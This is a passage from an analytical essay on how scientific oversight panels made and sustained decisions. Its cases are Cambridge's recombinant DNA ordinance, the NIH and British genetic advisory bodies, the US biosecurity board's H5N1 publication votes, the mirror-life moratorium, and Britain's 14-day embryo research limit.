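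The laypeople also did not broaden the question. Park and Thacher would have liked them to ask who stood to gain from genetic engineering and what people would use it for. The board called for the widest possible discussion of the ethics and insisted that scientists should not decide among themselves how to balance the risks and benefits, but it regarded the "philosophical issues" as outside its task. Sullivan's letter had set the agenda before the first witness spoke, much as the organisers' programme had at Asilomar.

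The board's largest effect may have been on the councillors. They had imposed the pause by a single vote, while the mayor pressed for a ban. The board, which nobody could dismiss as Harvard's, then recommended letting the work proceed. Without that advice, the council could easily have banned P3 research, although it might also have lost interest as scientists elsewhere grew calmer.

### A law that lapsed and came back

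The Cambridge system is still running after almost fifty years, although it nearly ended after three. By spring 1979 the city's Biohazards Committee had lost so many members that its chair expected to have no lawful committee left. In 1980 Biogen, a biotechnology company headquartered in Switzerland, wrote to the city about opening a laboratory, and its letter revealed that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules. The repeal seems to have made little practical difference until then, because Harvard and MIT still answered to the NIH. This suggests that the local law had affected the universities less than its fame implied.

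It mattered more for companies, which the federal guidelines did not bind. The city brought the residents' board back in December 1980 to question Biogen. The inquiry established that many buildings around the site were served by wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. No national guideline could have contained that detail. Biogen said that it would sterilise its waste before releasing it. Months of testimony about university laboratories had evidently not persuaded one former board member to trust an industrial one. Speaking at a hearing as "Mrs. Average Citizen", she said that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened" of what she called a DNA factory.

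In April 1981 the council passed a revised ordinance by 8 votes to 1, with Vellucci opposed. It covered private firms and made them share the cost of enforcement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but had successfully opposed an annual full public review of its permit, arguing that the city could then withdraw approval for an expensive building at any time.

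Cambridge's later rules, set out in *Recombinant DNA Technology* (City of Cambridge, 1993), require annual permits, worker training, medical surveillance and accident reports, and ban work at the highest containment level. The fine is only $300 a day for each violation, but the health commissioner can close a dangerous laboratory at once. Each institution's safety committee must include someone from the surrounding community, though the city's own committee need not include a layperson. Much of the system's durability comes from its legal form. If the NIH ever abolishes its guidelines, the last version stays in force in Cambridge. The highest court in Massachusetts had also strengthened such rules in the mid-1980s, when it decided in a case about toxic chemicals that federal law did not override stricter local health regulations.

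### Did the rules help the biotechnology industry?

Cambridge Day reports that some 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge, so the ordinance did not drive the industry away. In *Consensus from Controversy*, Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue that the ordinance, the most restrictive on biosafety in the country, created a business-friendly environment that anchored the industry there.

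The best evidence for this is in Biogen's internal papers, which Scheffler has studied. One of the company's executives in Geneva knew that Cambridge had tougher rules than other places, but preferred it because the dispute there was over and nobody could predict what the neighbouring towns would do. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, ran into that unpredictability when it first chose Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. About 200 residents turned up to discuss the plan, the aldermen would not issue a permit, and the company gave up. It then tried Boston, where hundreds of people attended hearings in the Mission Hill neighbourhood, and in 1982 it settled in Cambridge.

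But this evidence compares settled rules with unsettled ones, so it is of little use in judging whether strict rules are better for business than lenient ones. California's industry grew quickly at first, and in 1982 the New York Times gave looser regulation as a reason. Biogen's scientific advisers also considered it vital to be near MIT or Harvard, which in practice meant Cambridge, whatever its laws. By then the city also had its own reasons to welcome companies, because factories were closing and a new state law limited property taxes. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that before a hearing, Vellucci privately told him "I'm going to roast you", but said not to worry because he wanted the company there.

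The industry's lobby, the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, eventually promoted ordinances modelled on Cambridge's to other towns. Its version gave local health boards the power to approve work and left out public hearings. The companies valued predictability much more than public participation.

The Cambridge Public Health Department reports in *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) that community members on safety committees build goodwill over time, and that residents now complain about noise, light and parking. The department runs the system and is bound to think well of it, but the change in complaints supports its view. No resident came to object when Biogen applied to expand in 1982.

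Historians have perhaps drawn too sharp a contrast between Asilomar and Cambridge, since Asilomar admitted reporters and the Cambridge board held some of its sessions in private. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, a collection of interviews by the historian Charles Weiner helped give Asilomar its reputation in the history of science for self-regulation and strategic secrecy, and Cambridge its reputation for participation and openness.

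### The NIH committee after 1978

The NIH at first kept its technical and public advisers apart. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee dealt with the science, while the Director's Advisory Committee made policy recommendations, according to the National Library of Medicine's *NIH Director's Advisory Committee meets to discuss recombinant DNA guidelines* (1977). In 1978 Joseph Califano, the health secretary, ordered the NIH to add outsiders to the technical committee. The committee grew to 25 members, about a third of them non-scientists, and one of the newcomers, the former congressman Ray Thornton, later became its chairman. The National Library of Medicine records that Paul Berg and several other scientists protested, fearing that laymen would not understand the complex science.

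The enlarged committee oversaw the major relaxation of the rules that began in December 1978, which scientists had wanted and the evidence from Falmouth supported. If Berg expected the newcomers to hold up research, he was wrong. The record is weaker evidence against the fear he actually expressed, since a committee can reach sensible decisions while a third of its members follow the others' lead. It is also hard to identify any part of the relaxation that the non-scientists caused. An all-scientist committee would probably have loosened the rules too, perhaps sooner.

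It is unclear how lay these members were. BioCentury's *RAC advocates win a compromise* describes a later membership formula that reserved places for people knowledgeable in fields such as law, professional standards, public attitudes, the environment and occupational health. A law professor or an ethicist such as LeRoy Walters would qualify. Members like these brought other useful kinds of expertise, but including them did not give a voice to people without any expertise.

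Laypeople's influence is easiest to see in gene therapy, the treatment of patients by altering their genes. By 1982 the committee was running short of work because laboratory research had proved generally safe. A presidential commission suggested that it could review proposals to put recombinant DNA into people, and Martin Cline's unauthorised attempt on two patients had shown that such proposals needed review. In 1984 the NIH appointed a broad but expert-only working group of four laboratory scientists, three clinicians, three ethicists, three lawyers and two specialists in public policy. It had no patient or lay member.

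*Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) uses the minutes to reconstruct how the group wrote its best-known sentence. (Walters was a member.) The group's draft guidance covered treatments that affect only the patient, and most of the 15 public comments on it were about minor technical points. Nobody had yet said what the committee would do about germline changes, which descendants inherit. Over lunch on 1 April 1985, three members drafted a paragraph on this: Susan Gottesman, a laboratory scientist; James Childress, an ethicist; and Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar. W. French Anderson, another laboratory scientist, then made the wording firmer. The final wording was that the committee "will not, at present, entertain proposals for germ-line alterations".

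That policy stayed in the NIH guidance until 2019, and the NIH's director cited it in 2015 as a reason not to fund the editing of embryos. Two of the three people who drafted it were not scientists, so it shows what ethicists and lawyers can contribute. But its longevity is less impressive because for most of those years no one could edit human embryos with any precision, so the rule barely restricted researchers. It also applied only to research with NIH support, and from 2016 Congress blocked clinical attempts by forbidding the US drug regulator, the FDA, to consider them.

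The committee also made oversight more open by reviewing gene therapy proposals in public, whereas the FDA received them in confidence. Walters and colleagues add that the offer of public review prevented the creation of a new regulatory agency, which several congressional leaders wanted in the mid-1980s. When the FDA took over sole responsibility for approving the trials in 1996, Harold Varmus, then the NIH director, decided to abolish the committee. After members of Congress and bioethics advocates protested, he kept it but cut it from 25 members to 15, acknowledging its importance to the public as a "societal platform" for discussing the science and its ethics. After a patient died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, the committee gave people a place to discuss such events openly.

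The committee's work dwindled all the same. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026) reports that under criteria adopted in 2016, only about 1% of the relevant proposals needed its review. In 2019 the NIH ended that review and replaced the committee with a new panel, NExTRAC, whose members included patient and public representatives alongside scientists and ethicists. The new panel was more mixed than the old committee, but this did not protect it, and it was much shorter-lived. In May 2025 its members learned that the government was closing it as part of an efficiency drive, and they met for the last time that September. NExTRAC advised on emerging technologies in general and did not review individual treatments, so no company or laboratory was waiting for its approval.

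### Britain's advisory group and its secrets

Britain planned from the outset to give employees seats on its national committee. In November 1976 Shirley Williams, the education secretary, told Parliament that the new Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group would examine laboratories' proposals, assess the hazards and advise on precautions (Hansard, 1976). A month later she named the chairman, Sir Gordon Wolstenholme, and 12 other members. Most were scientists or doctors, and two came from the companies Beecham and ICI. The government would add members to represent employees once it had finished its consultations.

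Those first appointments help to separate what the employees' representatives changed from what would have happened anyway. The terms of reference in Hansard (1976) already covered health monitoring, staff training and records of each laboratory's safety officers. The representatives had not yet joined the group, so they cannot have argued for these duties as members. The government may well have included the duties with the unions in mind, but that would be a result of the unions' standing in British working life, not of who sat on the group. Cambridge is better evidence of members' own influence, because the residents there recommended additions to an existing text.

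The presence of union members had a more visible effect on secrecy. The group reviewed individual proposals, and a company's proposal might reveal a future product. On 16 December 1977 the group adopted a special procedure for six months, which Williams described to Parliament in January (Hansard, 1978). If the chairman agreed that a proposal was commercially sensitive enough, only members with no conflicting interest who had signed a confidentiality declaration would see it. All other proposals, which Williams expected to be the majority, would still go to the whole group.

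The members nominated by the Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions, abstained from the vote and had not signed by the time Williams spoke. One MP asked by what authority the chairman had "banned" them. He had not formally banned them, since they could take part if they signed. The rule on conflicting interests could also exclude a member who worked for a competitor. For the time being, this arrangement settled the matter in the companies' favour. The companies could submit sensitive work, and the union nominees had to either sign and stay silent about it or be excluded.

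Agreeing to keep a company's secrets was more awkward for lay representatives than for scientists. A scientist on the group could do so without letting anyone down, but a union member who learned of a laboratory hazard might have been unable to warn the people who worked there, and warning them was arguably the reason to have a union member. Any mixed body that reviews commercial work is likely to face the same problem. Companies will not show their plans to people who may repeat them, and representatives who cannot report back are of limited use to those they represent. A permit system like the one in Cambridge eases the problem because it deals mainly with a company's premises and safety procedures and does not need to examine as much of its product plans.

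The government abolished the group in 1984. In Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*, the minister Peter Brooke explained that experts increasingly agreed the hazards, "though real", were smaller than people had feared, and that industry was moving to large-scale processes that called for different advice. The work passed to a new committee under the Health and Safety Commission, which was responsible for safety in all workplaces. Unions and employers already had nominees on the commission, so employees had an established voice in the system that now covered recombinant DNA. Stewart's *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering* reports that the new committee and the safety inspectorate later proposed making scientists seek permission for experiments and extending the regulations to more techniques than the 1978 laboratory rules covered.

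## How have expert panels judged research that could be misused?

Union nominees on Britain's genetic advisory group had to agree to keep companies' secrets confidential or be excluded when the group reviewed them. The US government avoided such a dispute by appointing specialists with security clearances to its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on biological research that could be misused to cause harm.

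The board grew out of fears of bioterrorism. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, a committee led by Gerald Fink of MIT met between April 2002 and January 2003 to consider how to reduce the threat of biological weapons without holding back the life sciences. The committee recommended a standing board, and the health department chartered one in March 2004. The Scientist's *New US board for biosecurity* reported that the board would rely on voluntary guidelines, with no penalties for people who ignored them.

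### Members, clearances and the NIH

HHS's *Charter, National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012) allowed up to 25 voting members, all with at least a Secret security clearance. They served as individual experts, not as representatives of groups. The listed fields of expertise ranged from virology to law enforcement and scientific publishing, and included "public perspective". One member, Susan Ehrlich, was a retired appeals court judge, but she was there for her knowledge of law, so the board was still expert-only.

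The charter also gave a large role to the NIH, which funded much of the research the board discussed. An NIH employee prepared and approved the agenda of every meeting.

The board's first case was the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, which government scientists reconstructed in 2005. The board quickly supported publishing the work, without much public debate, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) in *Restricted Science*.

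### The two bird flu papers

The next case concerned H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people. By January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Some scientists thought the true death rate was much lower, because mild cases went uncounted. The virus did not pass easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it ever could.

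In 2011 two NIH-funded teams altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one team and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and US officials asked the board for advice. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

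In December the board recommended that the journals publish the main findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Members thought the possible harm from full publication outweighed the benefits for vaccines and for monitoring the virus in birds. *Engaging the normative question* calls this a utilitarian argument because it chooses the option with the best balance of expected benefits and harms. Virologists can help estimate those benefits and harms, but deciding how many lives must be at risk to justify keeping knowledge from other scientists is a value judgment.

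Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks might need the missing details, so the board also wanted a secure way to pass them to people with a legitimate reason to see them. Officials later concluded that they could not set up such a system quickly, if at all. That ruled out the compromise and left a choice between publishing the papers and suppressing them. The National Academies' *Official Statements* lists a World Health Organization (WHO) warning of 30 December that the research could undermine an international agreement on pandemic preparedness reached that year.

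In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the moratorium, which lasted about a year. As at Asilomar, researchers paused their own work, but this time they had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm.

### A split vote

The authors clarified their results and presented unpublished data at a WHO meeting on the papers in February, and afterwards they revised the papers. The board met behind closed doors on 29 and 30 March. Members read the new versions, questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing. They unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

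NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data might improve surveillance, and that other countries would resent the United States for withholding information about a disease that threatened them more. The minority believed that Fouchier's viruses seemed about as dangerous as the original strain, and that his paper could directly help someone do harm. They doubted that health services could make much use of the data soon, since existing surveillance could not detect a newly transmissible virus in time.

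So the members disagreed about a fact after reading the same paper, and a lack of specialists could not have caused the disagreement. All six dissenters supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, so they were not simply defending their earlier position. New evidence clearly influenced the board, and the failure to find a way to share the details privately probably did too. The two effects are hard to separate.

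One of the six, Michael Osterholm, an infectious-disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, blamed the organisers. In a letter that leaked in April, he wrote that the agenda and choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he did not allege a sinister motive. He complained that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and that the decision would affect them. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) also reports that Ehrlich thought Osterholm's points were valid and worth serious discussion. The article appeared in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own centre publishes.

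Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible, denied the charge point by point, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and found no comments from Osterholm. She argued that the board's own members were the impartial experts and that many of them had found the briefing thorough, though she could not discuss its contents.

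Patterson's reply answers the charge of deliberate bias fairly well, but it does less to address Osterholm's worry about conflicts of interest. The NIH had paid for both studies, organised the meeting that judged them, and then helped to decide what to do with the advice. Its director, Francis Collins, announced on 20 April that he and the health secretary agreed with full publication (Akst, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*). Adding laypeople to the board would not have removed that conflict, though an independent secretariat might have.

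### From advice to rules, and what replaced them

The board had more trouble getting the government to act on its general advice than on its advice about the two papers. In June 2007 it proposed a system for overseeing dual-use research, but the government had still not officially responded in late 2011, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. The government issued a policy based on the proposal in March 2012, in the middle of the bird flu dispute. The policy required extra scrutiny of federally funded projects that involved any of 15 dangerous microbes or toxins and were likely to have one of seven worrying effects. The government took nearly five years to act, and did so once the subject was in the newspapers, so the quality of the advice was at most part of the reason.

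Several safety lapses that federal laboratories reported in 2014, including the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials, prompted the next round of review. None involved altered pandemic viruses, but that October the White House paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives a microbe new or stronger properties. It then consulted widely through two National Academies symposia, a contractor's analysis of risks and benefits, public comments and a study by the board.

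The board's advice of May 2016 was fairly permissive. It judged that existing rules adequately covered most gain-of-function research, and proposed an extra review before funding only for a small class of experiments that could produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. In 2017 the government adopted a review of this kind and ended the pause. The health department carried out the review, at a level above the agency that wanted to fund the work. Epstein traces that structure to a 2013 framework for H5N1 research, so the board had refined an existing idea.

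By March 2023 the board had become stricter. In *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science*, it recommended reviewing a wider range of experiments and ending blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance. A new policy in May 2024 followed much of this advice. In Senate testimony, Wolinetz (2024) credited the American rules to outside studies and years of work by Congress, government committees and advisory bodies, with the board as one contributor among many.

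Epstein thinks the 2024 policy left out the most important safeguard in the 2013 framework, which was that scientists should create a dangerous virus only if it could also evolve naturally. If the virus is very unlikely to evolve naturally, a laboratory that creates it is preparing for a threat that would exist only because of the laboratory.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump issued an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear which rules applied in the meantime. The replacement was released on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

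The United States Government's new policy (2026) replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research on any biological agent that could seriously harm society, rather than working from a list of microbes. The ban covers the reconstruction of extinct agents, and Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the 1918 virus as an example. The government will therefore no longer fund the kind of work that the board cleared for publication in 2005.

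Scientists' reactions were mixed. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter control, told reporters that the vague wording could make the policy either too lax or too strict. Huxiu also reports that 40 projects stopped in 2025 would stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the bans would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

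Borderline projects now go to a new federal review body of officials and specialists in fields such as microbiology, law enforcement and ethics. It is expert-only, like the old board. The funding agencies set it up, though the government calls it an "independent third-party" body. The old board seems to have little left to do. NIH's page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* lists five voting members and no meeting since November 2024. The board's last listed task was to advise on AI models and other software that could help someone design a dangerous microbe.

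The board's advice shaped American policy for about 14 years, until a new administration ended the policies. It could do so without Congress because they were executive guidance. Lay members on the board would probably not have saved the policies, since NExTRAC, the NIH panel with patient and public members, closed in the same period. Eos' *Trump Terminates Entire National Science Board* counts 152 advisory committees eliminated at science agencies.

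### Mirror life

With bird flu, the board gave its advice after the experiments. Scientists have tried to act much earlier on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things mostly use only one. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Nobody has made one yet, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

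In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that mirror bacteria could threaten people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create them and funders not to support the work unless strong evidence of safety emerged. One of the 38, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up, much as Paul Berg had given up his tumour-virus experiment. The group was broader than the one at Asilomar and included immunologists and ecologists, but it was still made up only of experts.

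The discussion continued at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025. The following July, the US policy barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms by classing it, in a footnote, as dangerous gain-of-function research.

That took 19 months, while the biosecurity board had waited almost five years for a response to its 2007 proposal. Both groups were expert-only, so composition doesn't explain the difference. The 38 scientists were asking for a ban on something that nobody could yet do and few people wanted to, when the White House was already writing a stricter policy. The ban has hardly affected researchers so far, so it is too early to call it durable.

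John Glass, another of the 38, told Nature that "pretty much everyone" thinks creating mirror life is a very bad idea, but there is less agreement on where research should stop. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains that individual mirror molecules are harmless by comparison and could lead to better medicines. A ban that began too early on the path from molecules to cells would prevent some of those medicines, while one that began too late might leave a reckless laboratory only a few steps from creating mirror life. Patients therefore have an interest in where the line falls, and since the scientists published their reasoning, secrecy was no reason to leave patients out.

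### Does secrecy rule out lay members?

Laypeople can hold security clearances, which depend on a person's background and reliability, not on a degree in virology. Yet the usual argument for keeping them off a body like the biosecurity board is that all members need clearances to read dangerous material before anyone knows whether it is safe to release. Ehrlich, who was not a scientist, read the same papers as the virologists. In Congress, the Risky Research Review Act would create a new board of eight specialists with clearances, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*. Congress could add a lay member and still require clearances.

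A better reason to exclude laypeople is that they may not understand the material. In March 2012 the board had to decide whether particular viruses were both dangerous and transmissible, and a lay member could have done little more than choose which virologists to believe. But a layperson could have helped answer the December question of how much risk to accept for the sake of open science, because that didn't require knowing anything about the mutations.

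Giving a few laypeople security clearances would protect the secrets and add panel members who have no scientific career at stake. But people who pass the checks and accept a duty of silence are not a cross-section of the public, and they cannot tell their neighbours what they have learned. The arrangement therefore suits ordinary citizens, who speak only for themselves, better than members who represent an affected community. The 2026 policy comes close to this arrangement at the local level by encouraging research institutions to put community members on their review panels and suggesting non-disclosure agreements to protect sensitive information.

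Panels could also split their sessions, with cleared experts estimating the danger in private and a mixed group then discussing in public what level of danger is acceptable. The consultation of 2014 to 2016 worked roughly like this, with open symposia and public comments alongside the expert studies, though it concerned a general policy. Splitting the sessions protects technical details and lets members speak freely to the people they represent. However, the mixed group depends on a summary, and whoever writes it can steer the result. Osterholm thought that even cleared specialists had received a one-sided picture. Letting dissenting experts write their own summary would reduce this risk. Split sessions also take time, which may be short when a journal is waiting to publish.

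Publishing its reasons is the least burdensome step for a panel. The board's 2012 findings set out the majority and minority views without revealing the methods, so outsiders could see that the experts disagreed and roughly why. Later reviews were less open. In *High Risk Research* (2026), GAO, Congress's audit office, urged the health department to tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces risks. The new federal review body must name its members and report its recommendations every year, but it may leave out security information and business secrets. Outside evaluators who see AI companies' unpublished data have to make similar omissions.

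Laypeople still have no vote when a board publishes its reasons, and outsiders cannot use those reasons to settle a dispute about evidence that stays secret. Kawaoka's paper appeared in Nature about five weeks after the board's meeting, so any virologist could check the board's conclusions about it. But the classified briefing stayed secret, so outsiders still cannot tell whether Osterholm or Patterson described it correctly.

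## Why did the 14-day limit on embryo research last?

Britain's limit on embryo research has lasted much longer than the American policies the biosecurity board helped shape. It has been in force since 1991, under governments of both main parties, and many other countries have copied it.

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* bars the regulator from licensing anyone to keep or use a human embryo after the primitive streak appears. The Act treats the streak as appearing no later than 14 days after the egg and sperm are mixed, so a laboratory has to stop at day 14 or when the streak appears, whichever comes first.

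The primitive streak is a structure that forms when the embryo starts to sort its cells into the three layers that later develop into the body. Until about then, an embryo can still split into twins or merge with another embryo. Someone who thinks that a human individual cannot become two individuals therefore has a reason to draw a line at the streak. Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?* explains that the groove that gives rise to the nervous system appears later, around day 17, although many people believe that the streak is the beginning of the nervous system.

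### The American board that proposed it first

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. Her birth showed that human embryos could survive outside the body. The Ethics Advisory Board of the US health department reported in 1979 after a detailed consultation. According to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, the board cautiously supported embryo research on several conditions. One was that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, which then seemed more than enough time.

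A lawyer chaired the board, and federal rules allowed the department to appoint members of the general public alongside scientists, doctors and ethicists. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that both this board and its later British counterpart held meetings in person and reviewed hundreds of letters from the public. Consulting people outside science therefore does not alone explain why Britain's rule was more durable.

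The two countries differed much more in what their governments did next. The US department never adopted the report, and it let the board lapse in 1980. The department's own rules required the board to review IVF research before the department could fund it, so funding for that research stopped too. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* notes that an NIH panel endorsed the limit again in 1994. Two years later Congress barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. No federal statute limited how long privately funded laboratories could grow embryos.

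### The Warnock Committee

The British government appointed its own committee in 1982 and chose the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair it. The committee had to consider the social, ethical and legal implications of the new techniques and recommend policies and safeguards. This was a much wider task than that of the Cambridge residents, who could consider only health risks.

The Warnock committee's 16 members included doctors, a lawyer, a theologian, a social worker and the developmental biologist Anne McLaren. It was more a mix of professions than a mix of experts and ordinary citizens. Warnock, who chaired it, saw her lack of expertise in the subject as an advantage. In BioNews' *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14-day rule*, she said that opponents of embryo research thought scientists and doctors had no regard for morality and would not have trusted one as chair. She thought a lawyer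 would have been "a bit suspect too".

Most members of the public who took part did so by post. Hammond-Browning's *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (2015) counts 695 submissions from the public and nearly 300 from organisations and individuals working in the field, 21 of them oral. The government never published this evidence, and the committee's report doesn't explain how the members weighed it. When Hammond-Browning returned to the House of Commons Library in 2014, most of the organisations' submissions had gone missing. The committee heard from many people, but outsiders cannot check whether the submissions influenced its conclusions.

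Neither the committee's members nor the public could agree on the moral standing of the embryo. Some people held that an embryo deserves full protection from fertilisation onwards. Others thought researchers should be free to use embryos for as long as they could keep them alive. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) explains that the committee asked what protection the law should give an embryo and decided not to rule on when a person begins. It looked for a rule that people with opposing views could accept.

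The committee considered setting the cut-off at day 5, when an embryo begins to implant in the womb, or day 11, when implantation ends. Cavaliere credits McLaren with proposing day 14 because that is when the primitive streak appears, the point at which McLaren would have been inclined to say "This is when I began being me". Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* credits Warnock, who wanted a number of days because she thought a successful law needs certainty. Both accounts may be right, since McLaren gave a biological reason for the limit and Warnock's number of days made it easier to enforce. An inspector can check a date in a laboratory's records much more easily than a stage of development.

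Three of the committee's 16 members refused to endorse any embryo research, and seven opposed creating embryos specifically for research, which the report nevertheless recommended allowing. Outside the committee, people on both sides called the limit arbitrary, since nothing morally important seems to separate an embryo of 13 days from one of 15. They also complained that the committee had avoided the main question of what an embryo is, which they thought had to be answered before anyone could say whether it deserves protection. The philosopher John Harris, who supported research, objected to the weight the committee gave to people's feelings.

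Cavaliere replies that the critics misunderstood the committee's job, which was to produce a workable rule and maintain public trust. This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, since speed limits are also arbitrary and people still benefit from having one. It is a weaker answer to someone who believes that an embryo is a person. For that critic, the limit permits killing for the first two weeks, so the compromise gave much more to the researchers.

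### From a hostile vote to a statute

The report came out in 1984 and at first failed to persuade Parliament. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned all research on IVF embryos. The bill never became law, but the vote is strong evidence that a varied committee with a trusted chair had not settled the matter.

The Act came six years after the report. Hammond-Browning, drawing on the sociologist Michael Mulkay, credits scientists, who presented an increasingly united case to politicians and the public while their religious opponents became divided. Warnock told BioNews that the proposals got through Parliament only because the limit was a definite number of days. These explanations are fairly compatible, since campaigning scientists could point to a limit they would go to prison for breaking, which made it easier for an uneasy MP to vote for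 research.

The limit did little to hold back researchers who wanted to study older embryos, because they had no means of doing so. But it had a large effect on Parliament, helping to move it from voting for a ban to allowing research up to day 14.

### A regulator that no doctor can chair

The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research. The UK government describes the system as the first of its kind in the world. The HFEA decides on licences itself, so it has more power than a purely advisory body.

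The regulator's founding Act applies Warnock's point about trust to the regulator's membership. Neither the chair nor the deputy chair may be a current or former doctor, or anyone who has worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body or helped to commission or fund such research. People from these groups must make up at least a third of the other members, but fewer than half. At least one must be a doctor, and at least one must have worked with eggs, sperm or embryos.

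The formula guarantees that the board has some technical knowledge and prevents the professions it regulates from outvoting everyone else. It does not guarantee ordinary citizens a place, because the remaining members can be lawyers, managers or ethicists. The health secretary appoints all the members, so the board is not fully independent of politics. But the formula has survived several revisions of the Act and still applied when the authority issued its *Standing orders* (2026).

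The approval of mitochondrial donation shows how the arrangement can work for a new technique. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and contain a little DNA of their own, which children normally inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause serious disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, before or after fertilisation. The mother can then have a genetically related child with a lower risk of disease. A daughter born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her children.

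The HFEA convened scientific panels to review the safety of mitochondrial donation, ran a public consultation on the ethics, and reported to ministers. In 2015 Parliament approved regulations that made Britain the first country to allow the procedure. Clinics still need a licence from the HFEA, which also considers each patient's case separately. Scientists assessed the risks, elected politicians made the main value judgement, and a regulator with a non-medical majority controlled how the procedure was used. This arrangement gave MPs an alternative to banning the procedure or leaving the matter to doctors.

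Cavaliere is less comfortable with supporters' arguments. They argued that the techniques would be beneficial and had become feasible, and scientists soon used the same two arguments for extending the 14-day limit. If those arguments are enough, any limit will be lifted as soon as researchers are able to exceed it.

### When researchers reached day 13

Until 2016 nobody had kept a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than about a week. That year a British team and an American team reported reaching 12 or 13 days. Both ended their experiments by day 14 or when the primitive streak appeared. The law required the British team to stop, but the Americans were respecting an international norm, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*. So the limit could restrain scientists without a statute, at least when they had only just reached it and the field was watching.

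Calls to extend the 14-day limit began almost at once. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, held a workshop on the subject. Its former chair, Jonathan Montgomery, concluded that Parliament was unlikely to change the law without a much clearer scientific case. The Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views* quotes him as saying the workshop had found no particular reason to expect rapid progress.

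The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, acted sooner than Parliament. In 2021 it stopped prohibiting research that grows embryos past 14 days. It set no new limit, but said that such work should go ahead only after special scientific and ethical review, and only where the law allowed it and the public broadly supported it.

The British regulator, the HFEA, followed when its board considered the question in November 2024. Chief executive Peter Thompson said some people oppose an extension because they oppose all embryo research, while others want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before going further. The board acknowledged both views but recommended a longer limit, of 28 days according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Right To Life UK, which campaigns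 against embryo research, accused the regulator of ignoring overwhelming opposition in an earlier consultation. Anyone can respond to a consultation, so the responses show how strongly campaigners feel but are a poor guide to public opinion.

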